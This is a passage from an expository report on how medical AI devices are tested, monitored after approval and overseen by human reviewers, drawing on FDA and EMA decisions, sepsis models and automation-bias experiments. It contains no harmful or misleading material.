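According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of Epic's sepsis model as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic told TechTarget that most of the critical studies concerned its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting to each site. That is a fair description of the product, but those features do not help patients at hospitals that have not switched.

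### Choices after a poor result

When a model fails a test, its developer can narrow its context of use, retrain and retest it, let it abstain on difficult cases, or abandon it.

The easiest option is to narrow the model's intended use. If a network fails only on images from one make of scanner, the company can exclude that make. EMA accepts that limits in the training data may remain, and wants the documentation to state them and recommend other methods for the patients concerned. The risk is that the company searches for a group where the model happens to do well. If a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing in any one group, and the company tries 20 separate groups, it has a 64% chance of at least one pass. The company therefore needs to confirm the model's performance on new patients from the chosen group, unless it named the group beforehand or has a good technical reason for choosing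 it.

Retraining is appropriate when the cause of a failure is known, as when Epic let hospitals adapt the model to their own patients. Each retraining requires a new test set, which can take years to collect for a rare disease. Retraining is hardly an option during a pivotal trial, because the company must go back to the regulator and amend the statistical analysis plan for any change to the model.

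#### Letting the model abstain

A model that reports how certain it is can pass its least certain cases to people, as the draft *Annex 22* suggests for vials marked "undecided". Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, or 90%. On the 200 cases where it is least certain, it gets only 140 right, or 70%. If people take over those 200, the model gets 760 of the remaining 800 right, or 95%.

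The company can truthfully report 95%, but the patients include the other 200. How they fare depends on the people who take over.

| Human accuracy on the 200 cases | Correct among all 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 880 | 88% |
| 70% | 900 | 90% |
| 85% | 930 | 93% |
| 95% | 950 | 95% |

If the specialists are 70% accurate on these cases, the arrangement gains nothing and requires 200 human reviews. Below 70%, it does harm. The company cannot fill in the table with the specialists' accuracy on ordinary cases, because a slide too blurred for a network may also be hard for a pathologist to read. It has to measure their accuracy on these 200 cases, or on others that the model declined for the same reason.

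Abstention also works only if the model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. If it had abstained on 200 cases at random, it would have withheld about 180 correct answers, and its accuracy on the remaining 800 would still be 90%. A network that relies on a shortcut may give wrong answers with high confidence, so its worst errors could remain among the 800. Even in the favourable example, the model gives 40 wrong answers that no person has checked.

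#### Giving the model up

Withdrawing a model makes sense when the cause of the failure is unknown or when the older method works about as well. It is easier if staff can still use that method. A hospital that has stopped training staff to read a certain kind of image cannot simply switch the network off, and a trial sponsor needs people who can grade the biopsies by hand.

### Two devices that the FDA authorised largely on performance

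The FDA has authorised new types of AI device without requiring an explanation of each result. It used the De Novo route, in which it sets conditions, called special controls, that later devices of the same type must also meet.

#### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, autonomous software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A clinic without an eye specialist photographs the patient's retinas, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a referral. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary.

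The manufacturer enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed participants' eyes had never done so before and received four hours of training, so the study tested the software as clinics would use it. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's results.

The manufacturer had set thresholds of 85.0% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Among 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 173 of 198 with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). Both rates exceeded their thresholds, but the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85.0%.

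IDx-DR does not always give a result. It reported "insufficient quality" for 38 patients whose eyes the experts could grade, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83.2%, below the threshold. Under the instructions, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If all 38 are referred, sensitivity becomes 88.0% and specificity 85.7%, which meets both thresholds. Whether the device meets the sensitivity threshold therefore depends on whether clinics follow the instructions. A harsher calculation in the summary counts 35 patients without expert grades as having the disease, which puts sensitivity at 80.7%.

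In a separate study, staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, with three operators and two Topcon NW400 cameras. The software gave 23 of the patients the same answer every time. The authorisation covers only that camera model.

IDx-DR may not be a complete black box. The agency notes that its design can analyse specific disease features that matter to a retina specialist, and the special controls require a full technical description of the algorithm. But the controls do not require the software to show a clinic why a particular patient needs a referral. Most of the other controls concern clinical performance, operator training, labelling and later changes.

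#### Breast cancer risk from a mammogram

Allix5, which Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction* calls Clairity Breast, is closer to a pure black box. This deep learning model uses four mammogram images to estimate the chance that a woman has breast cancer or will develop it within five years. It does not use her recorded age, her family history or any other named risk factor. The FDA authorised it in May 2025. Innolitics' *Allix5* contains the decision summary.

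Clairity, the manufacturer, developed Allix5 with data from 22 clinical sites and tested it on 77,511 examinations of 44,112 patients at five others. The company aimed to show an AUC above 0.64, based on published results for traditional risk models, which use questionnaires about age and family history. Allix5 reached 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.72. The FDA counted this as a benefit over the older models. Testing Allix5 and a traditional model on the same women would have provided stronger evidence, and would have been closer to the comparison that the EMA expects from a drug developer.

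The agency also wanted to know how the model performed without women whose cancer the radiologist had already detected on the same mammogram. Excluding them removed only 439 examinations, about 0.6% of the total, but the AUC fell to 0.66. This lower figure is more useful for most patients, because a woman with a visible tumour needs a biopsy rather than a risk prediction. For Black women in this smaller set, the AUC was 0.63 (interval 0.59 to 0.66).

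An AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so the study also tested calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed ones. They mostly matched, but the model overestimated risk in the tenth of examinations with the highest scores, again excluding current cancers. It predicted an average risk of 8.65% for this group, and the observed rate was 5.73%. The FDA accepted the error because guidelines already recommend extra screening or other measures at risks of about 1.7% or 3%, so the same women would qualify either way. It did require a caution about scores above 5%.

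For some groups, the data were too sparse or the results were poor. Only 21 of the 1,738 examinations of women with breast implants were followed by cancer, and the interval for their AUC ran from 0.59 to 0.87. According to the label, the device's effectiveness has not been demonstrated for these women. The study also failed to demonstrate acceptable calibration for Asian women, women under 50 and women aged 65 or over. The FDA addressed these gaps in the labelling rather than excluding the groups. The EMA faced a similar choice over a liver biopsy tool that had weak results in early fibrosis.

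Clairity also tested the score by replacing one of the four images with another valid image from the same examination. The score changed by an average of 0.43 percentage points. That is small compared with a risk of 8%, but it could move a woman across a 1.7% threshold.

The FDA (2025) order requires manufacturers of future devices of this type to use test data independent of development, report discrimination and calibration by site, demographic group and imaging equipment, and justify their performance goals clinically. They must also describe the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs, but they don't have to provide a saliency map or a list of the features behind a woman's score. The device also has a smaller role in clinical decisions than IDx-DR, since doctors see the score after the radiologist has read the mammogram and may not use it as the sole basis for a decision.

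### Monitoring after approval

A frozen model's performance can still drift because of changes in patients, equipment or medical practice. EMA expects developers to monitor for drift and to define the limits of acceptable performance. Developers can have people grade a sample of cases by hand, and can also use test sets from an external quality control programme, much as laboratories do with blood samples.

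An alarm limit has to balance false alarms against slow detection. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time at approval, pathologists check 200 of its cases each month, and the company raises an alarm if accuracy in the sample falls below 86%. If the model's true accuracy hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 3% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is more than one in four. If true accuracy drops to 85%, the alarm will sound in about 60% of months, so the company may need two or three months to notice. With only 50 checked cases a month, false alarms would occur in about 12% of months, so a plan that gives a limit without a sample size is incomplete.

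For some models, outcomes arrive too late to be of much use in checking predictions. Clairity will need five years to learn whether this year's predictions were good, so its plan relies on earlier signs, such as changes to the mammography machines and shifts in each site's statistics. A shift in the scores does not prove that the model has become worse, since the patients may really be at higher risk, but it helps the company decide where to look. By contrast, Dutta and colleagues could calculate the sepsis model's performance weekly during the test at Mass General Brigham, and found no drift in just under six months.

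A successful model can cause drift. If alerts lead doctors to treat patients earlier, some of those patients never develop sepsis, so the alerts look like false alarms. Wong and colleagues describe changes in clinicians' behaviour as a recognised problem with no standard solution.

#### Change control

EMA wants performance re-evaluated after any non-trivial change to the hardware or software that supports a high-risk or high-impact model, including components from other suppliers. A manufacturer's update to a scanner's image-processing software could count even if the model's weights stay the same.

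For IDx-DR, the FDA approved a protocol that specifies how large a technical change must be before the manufacturer has to submit a new application. Under a newer arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, the FDA agrees in advance to particular changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast, software that reads pathology images to predict the course of a cancer, includes such a plan for adding scanners and file formats. These plans suit a black box well when the change is narrow, because the company can run the same slides through the old and new scanners and compare the scores.

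#### Suspension

A suspension plan should name the person who can stop the model, the result that requires them to do so, and the method to use instead. Without such rules, the decision will fall to the people with the most to lose from switching the model off. If the monthly sample of 200 gives a result below 86%, the company might check another 400 cases within a week, and it would stop the model after a second result below 86%. It might also stop the model immediately after a single dangerous error of a kind the risk analysis had ruled out.

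The company must also decide what to do about results it has already issued. If a scanner update in March caused a fault that staff found in June, someone has to identify the patients tested in between and decide who needs a new test. This is possible only if the system recorded which model version and scanner produced each result.

### What users learn about the model

A hospital can watch for these problems only if it knows how the developer tested the model. In their 2024 transparency principles, the American, Canadian and British regulators ask manufacturers to disclose a device's known biases and gaps in the data behind it, and to give prompt notice when the device changes or new information about it emerges.

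The order for Allix5 makes much of this a legal condition. The label must summarise the test methods, the patients and the results by subgroup, and name the groups for whom the device may not work. It must also report the device's current performance, including data from monitoring after launch, and the manufacturer must have a procedure for passing this on to users. A doctor could then learn that performance has declined since approval, which a label printed once would not show.

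For most devices, the public record contains much less. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not report the patients' ages. Fewer than half gave detailed results of performance studies. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the measured accuracy, and found an average score of 3.3.

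These audits cover public summaries, and a manufacturer may have told the FDA or its customers more. Epic, for example, makes the full details of how it developed its second sepsis model available to customers, according to Dutta and colleagues. But a hospital still choosing between products, or a researcher comparing them, has only the public information. Wong and colleagues could cite only a Microsoft Teams conversation with two Epic employees for the company's own tests of that model at three sites.

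## Designing human oversight and measuring whether it works

A held-out test set measures only the model's performance, but with many models, a person can accept or reject each output before it affects a patient. That person is part of the system and can also make mistakes. The EMA and the FDA want evidence on how people and models perform together, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, but neither text specifies how to measure it.

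### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the company in the FDA's Drug A example requires a doctor to approve each discharge that the model recommends. A doctor who sees only the score and the laboratory values behind it has little chance of noticing that the score is wrong. Examining the participant may give the doctor a reason to reject the recommendation by revealing information the model did not have, such as a rash or an earlier allergic reaction that nobody recorded.

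The doctor also needs the skill to recognise early signs of the reaction, enough time, and the authority to keep a patient in hospital against the model's advice. A company can undermine all of this without changing its written procedure. A doctor who has to review forty discharges an hour has 90 seconds for each. If overriding the model requires a form and a phone call while approving its advice takes one click, doctors will probably approve more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

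*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Oversight plans can easily cover the first two conditions and omit the others. A reviewer at the end of a night shift may be too tired to concentrate, and one who works for a clinical trial's sponsor may want the trial to finish on time.

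When a reviewer misses an error, the company needs to know why. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish four possible causes: the relevant sign was not available, or the reviewer overlooked it, misread it, or understood it but could not act. More training will not help a doctor whose screen never shows that the laboratory has changed its analyser. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

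### Four ways to involve a person

A person who reviews every output before it takes effect has a chance to stop any error. This is also the most work, and with a good model the reviewer mostly just agrees. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with a background in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The study was small and did not involve medicine, but a pathologist reviewing 80 slides that a model has mostly graded correctly is in a similar position.

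A company can instead send the reviewer only flagged cases, such as those where the model is uncertain or the image is unusual. The reviewer then has more time for each one, but never sees the errors the model makes with confidence.

Reviewers can also check a sample of outputs that have already taken effect. This is too late to prevent harm to the patients in the sample, though some errors may still be reversible. Its main use is to estimate the error rate and find patterns that nobody would notice in a single case.

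Finally, a person may only be able to stop the system. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 cases a week through a model, and a scanner update raises the model's error rate from 5% to 15%. That adds 100 errors a week, so stopping the model after two weeks instead of eight prevents 600 errors. This person doesn't correct individual outputs and depends on someone else's monitoring to know when to stop the model.

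Many systems need more than one of these arrangements. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects its mistakes on individual patients, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients. But having more overseers does not always improve protection. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that its two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

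### How review can add errors

Suppose a model makes a yes/no decision on 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers check every case and catch 40% of the errors, which corrects 200 and leaves 300. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which creates 190 new errors. Review therefore reduces the total from 500 errors to 490. At two minutes a case, it takes about 333 hours, or 33 hours for each error removed.

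Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. With *N* cases, *E* model errors, a catch rate *c* and a wrong-override rate *w*, the condition is:

*c* × *E* > *w* × (*N* − *E*), or *w* < *c* × *E* / (*N* − *E*)

If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers correct 40% of them, review reduces total errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs (0.4 × 500 / 9,500). If they overturned 3%, there would be 585 errors, more than the model made alone.

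The break-even rate falls as the model improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly change. The table compares three models checked by the same reviewers.

| Model errors in 10,000 cases | Corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review | Break-even wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 | 2.1% |
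| 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 | 0.4% |

Reviewers who reduce the errors of a mediocre model can more than double those of a very good one. In practice, their behaviour would probably change with the better model, since people who rarely see a mistake may override the model less often and also catch fewer of its mistakes.

Reviewing only flagged cases can work much better. Suppose the 500-error model flags the 1,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, and these include 300 of its errors. The same reviewers would correct 120 of those errors and wrongly overturn 14 of the 700 correct outputs. That would leave 394 errors, for a tenth of the work. As with abstention, this works only if the model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong.

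The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. If the 200 corrections caught cancers the model had missed and the 190 wrong overrides sent healthy people for a second scan, most hospitals would welcome the result. If the wrong overrides dismissed cancers the model had found, review might do more harm than good. A company should therefore report overrides that add a finding separately from those that remove one. For a decision with more than two possible answers, it also has to check that the reviewer's replacement is right, because a doctor who rejects a wrong dose can still choose another wrong one.

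### Experiments with wrong advice

Some experiments have found catch rates below 40% for specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

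| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows catch rates, the share of wrong suggestions that did not lead the radiologists into an error. More experienced radiologists caught more of them, but even the best group missed more than half. The study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and a real product with a different error rate could produce different figures.

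Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied AI-trained doctors who could choose whether to consult a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of six cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for doctors who received advice without planted errors. The trial had only 44 participants, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

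*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that users defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. This is a particular problem for black-box models, because companies are most likely to want them for tasks that have no simple check.

Researchers know less about which working conditions make automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, calls earlier research inconclusive on factors such as inexperience, workload and interface design, and finds conflicting evidence on time pressure. Developers therefore have to test whether giving reviewers more time makes them catch more errors.

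### Do explanations help reviewers?

A large test of EMA's idea that explanations help people review individual predictions had disappointing results. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

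Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half the participants also received image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

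With the biased model, participants who had explanations did 2.3 points better than those without, but the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be chance, though a modest benefit is still possible. Participants could have noticed the fault from the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

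A smaller study found that a saliency map added little benefit even when the model was useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from the saliency map could be due to chance. The conditions also came one after another, so some of the overall improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

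Written explanations from language models have done better in one recent trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and had them all diagnose the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, either alone, in a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

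Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw only a diagnosis and a short text did so 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether the text was accurate. The model also got 16 of 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it didn't. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after statistical adjustment for whether the model's output was correct, so the reasoning may have helped in some other way, perhaps by persuading them to accept correct advice.

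The ranked list of diagnoses did worst. Radiologists who received it matched the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, although doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. The comparison is tentative because the model was wrong on only seven of the 20 cases with the list and four with the reasoning.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors, but that biased output greatly reduced the benefit, with or without step-by-step reasoning. A developer who includes explanations in an oversight plan should therefore test them with the intended reviewers on cases the model gets wrong, because an average over all cases mostly measures what happens when the model is right.

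### When people and models do better together

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases, a doctor working alone is right on 850, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 765 cases and both are wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 220, where the model is right 135 times and the doctor 85 times. To beat the model, the pair has to settle more than 135 of these disagreements correctly, or over 61%. A doctor who always keeps to their own opinion settles 85 correctly, and one who always defers to the model settles 135, which only matches the model. To do better, the doctor needs some way to tell when the model is wrong in a disagreement.

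One solution is to divide the cases by the model's confidence. Leibig and colleagues simulated this on archived mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their model was less accurate than the average radiologist. But using the model's result where it was confident and the radiologist's original reading for the rest worked better than either alone. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's, and specificity 1.0 point higher. The radiologists had read the images without seeing the model's output, so automation bias could not affect them. In a live clinic, they would know that the model was less confident about the remaining cases, and might read them differently.

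Such results are not typical. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve on that better performance when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate.

Doctors using a model can perform much worse than the model alone, as a well-known trial found. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, in addition to their usual sources, for difficult diagnostic cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than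 the doctors without it. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on their output. But the doctors in the trial could consult the model as they pleased, and a formal review of each output might work better or worse.

A company that claims its reviewers make a model safer should report results for the model alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together, all on the same cases. If it reports only that reviewers do better with the model than without it, an assessor can't tell whether the reviewers are improving the model's results or making them worse. Keeping reviewers who slightly lower average accuracy can still be justified, for example if they prevent the most dangerous errors, but then the company should measure those errors.

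### Loss of skill

Oversight can also weaken over time if reviewers lose the skill to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, and in 22.4% of those they performed without the system afterwards.

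The researchers compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The study also does not show how long the fall would last. But it occurred among experienced specialists, and each period covered only a few months.

A loss of that size could make a company's review process harmful. If the reviewers of the 500-error model caught 30% of errors instead of 40%, and still wrongly overturned 2% of correct outputs, the final results would contain 540 errors, more than the model made on its own. Review had slightly reduced errors in the first year, but now it would add to them, even though the model's own accuracy would not change.

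The company can check whether reviewers are losing skill by regularly giving them cases without the model's output and comparing their results over time. These cases also give them practice. New staff need separate attention, since someone who has only worked with the model may never have acquired the skill.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on oversight rules. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He says the rules therefore create a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseers.

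Suppose a hospital buys a weak sepsis model because a nurse will check every alert. If the nurse has 90 seconds per alert and no extra information, the checks won't make patients much safer, but the nurse can be blamed for the model's errors.

A developer can test oversight like any other part of the system. Gaube and colleagues define its effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, which a developer can measure. The trials need not be enormous. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, randomly assigned 72 doctors to test a prompt meant to make them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the LLM's advice. A company could compare two screen designs or two staffing levels in the same way.

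Green would accept much of this. Green's proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that any planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. The reply is therefore convincing only if a company that finds a poor catch rate, such as 15%, has to redesign the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

Tests also do not fully resolve the objection. Reviewers in an experiment know they are being watched and may be more careful than they are in routine work. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot settle whether it is fair to hold one of them responsible for an error that most colleagues would also have missed. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that effective human oversight may be impossible for some tasks. In those cases, the model has to be good enough to use without it.

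### Utah's acne prescriptions

Regulators in Utah are trying an arrangement in which human review decreases as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults who fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

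1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, and every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

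To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot runs for 12 months and is not a state endorsement. The company is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm caused by the system's output. Auditors vetted by the state can receive data with patients' identities removed.

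The first stages should detect common problems. A fault that affects one patient in 50 has an 87% chance of occurring at least once among the first 100 patients, but a harm that affects one in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of occurring among 500. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about six in 1,000.

The agreement target is also imprecise. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 90% would reach the target about 6% of the time. Physicians may also agree too readily, because one who sees a reasonable prescription might approve it even if they would have chosen something else. This hardly matters for mild acne, but it matters more if the rash is not acne. Physicians could guard against this by recording their own diagnosis in some cases before they see the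 system's.

In the last stage, rare errors become hard to find. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A 10% sample will include at least one of the five in about 41% of months. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the errors they see, they will find at least one in about 18% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with problems that patients notice and report, but not with a patient who cancels the subscription because the cream didn't work. Sampling is better at detecting a general decline than at protecting individual patients. That limitation is easier to defend for acne treatment than for a drug with a narrow safe dose.

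Utah already had a larger scheme of this kind for renewing prescriptions, covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello says physicians review the output of Doctronic's system in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in its first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review, and an assessor would want its results before relying on the agreement rate.

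### Evidence an assessor can request

The most direct test of oversight is to plant errors among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, including those it makes with high confidence, and should be about as common. If half the outputs are wrong, reviewers will soon suspect all of them. In live work, someone also has to remove each planted error before it can affect a patient.

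Such tests need many cases. To measure a catch rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points, a company needs roughly 92 errors, or 1,840 cases if 5% are wrong. The wrong-override rate can be harder to estimate precisely enough. If reviewers wrongly overturn 20 of 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate could be from 1.2% to 3.1%. If the break-even rate is 2.1%, the company would not know whether its reviewers were reducing errors or adding them. It could run a larger test, or give reviewers better information to widen the gap between the two rates.

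An assessor can reasonably ask for:

- the catch rate on planted errors, by type of error and by reviewer, because a good average can hide one person who approves everything;
- the wrong-override rate on outputs known to be correct, measured in the same sessions, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting every output;
- the reading time per case under normal workload, and whether it falls towards the end of a shift;
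- results for the model alone, the reviewers alone and the two together on the same cases, with and without explanations if the product provides them;
- override logs that record who changed which output, why, and who turned out to be right, because the number of overrides alone does not show whether they helped;
- training records and regular results on cases without AI, similar to the operator monitoring in the draft *Annex 22*, to show that reviewers still have the skill the company is relying on.

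## A worked review: the liver biopsy tool accepted by the EMA

In February 2025 the EMA's committee for human medicines adopted the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI method, AIM-NASH. This tool from the Boston company PathAI scores liver biopsies in drug trials. Neural networks produce the scores and a pathologist reviews them. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the evidence in detail. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, the company's written answers to the agency's second round of questions, gives more figures.

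The process took more than four years. PathAI sent the EMA a first draft in October 2020, received advice on its development plan in November 2021 and submitted its results in June 2023.

### The disease and its scores

The tool is for trials in MASH (called NASH until 2023), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. PathAI (2025) has since renamed the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. A pathologist normally gives each biopsy four scores.

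| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in liver cells | 0 to 3 |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of inflammatory cells | 0 to 3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0 to 2 |
| Fibrosis | Scar tissue | 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis) |

The first three scores add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. Many trials enrol only patients with a total of at least 4, at least one point for each feature, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. After treatment, a trial may count a patient as a responder if fibrosis has improved by one stage and the activity score has not worsened. A one-point difference can therefore determine whether a patient enters the trial or counts as a responder.

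Pathologists often differ by a point when scoring the same biopsy. In one of PathAI's studies, pairs of pathologists gave the same score in 70% of cases for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Trials often use a panel of two readers, with a third to settle disagreements. The EMA accepted AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist, who would replace the panel. The context of use covers enrolment and outcomes in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, but only with slides scanned with the Aperio AT2.

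### From tissue to score

AIM-NASH works in two stages. In the first, image networks label every pixel of the scanned slide, for example as fat, a ballooned cell or scar tissue. PathAI trained them on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. The networks also detect artefacts such as blur and distinguish scar tissue caused by disease from the fibrous tissue of a normal liver.

In the second stage, the software turns the labelled tissue into a graph, a set of linked points that represents how the features are arranged on the slide. Graph networks, trained on slides that ten liver pathologists had scored, then convert the graph into the four scores.

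The training accounted for differences in how those ten pathologists scored. If one pathologist tended to score ballooning half a point too high, the network would learn an offset of +0.5 for that person and a separate estimate for the slide. When the tool scores a new biopsy, it uses only the estimate for the slide.

A pathologist can check much of the first stage. Coloured overlays show which areas the networks labelled as fat, inflammation, ballooning or scar, and the pathologist can zoom in and judge whether a cell marked as ballooned is ballooned. Unlike saliency maps, these overlays display labels that the scoring networks use.

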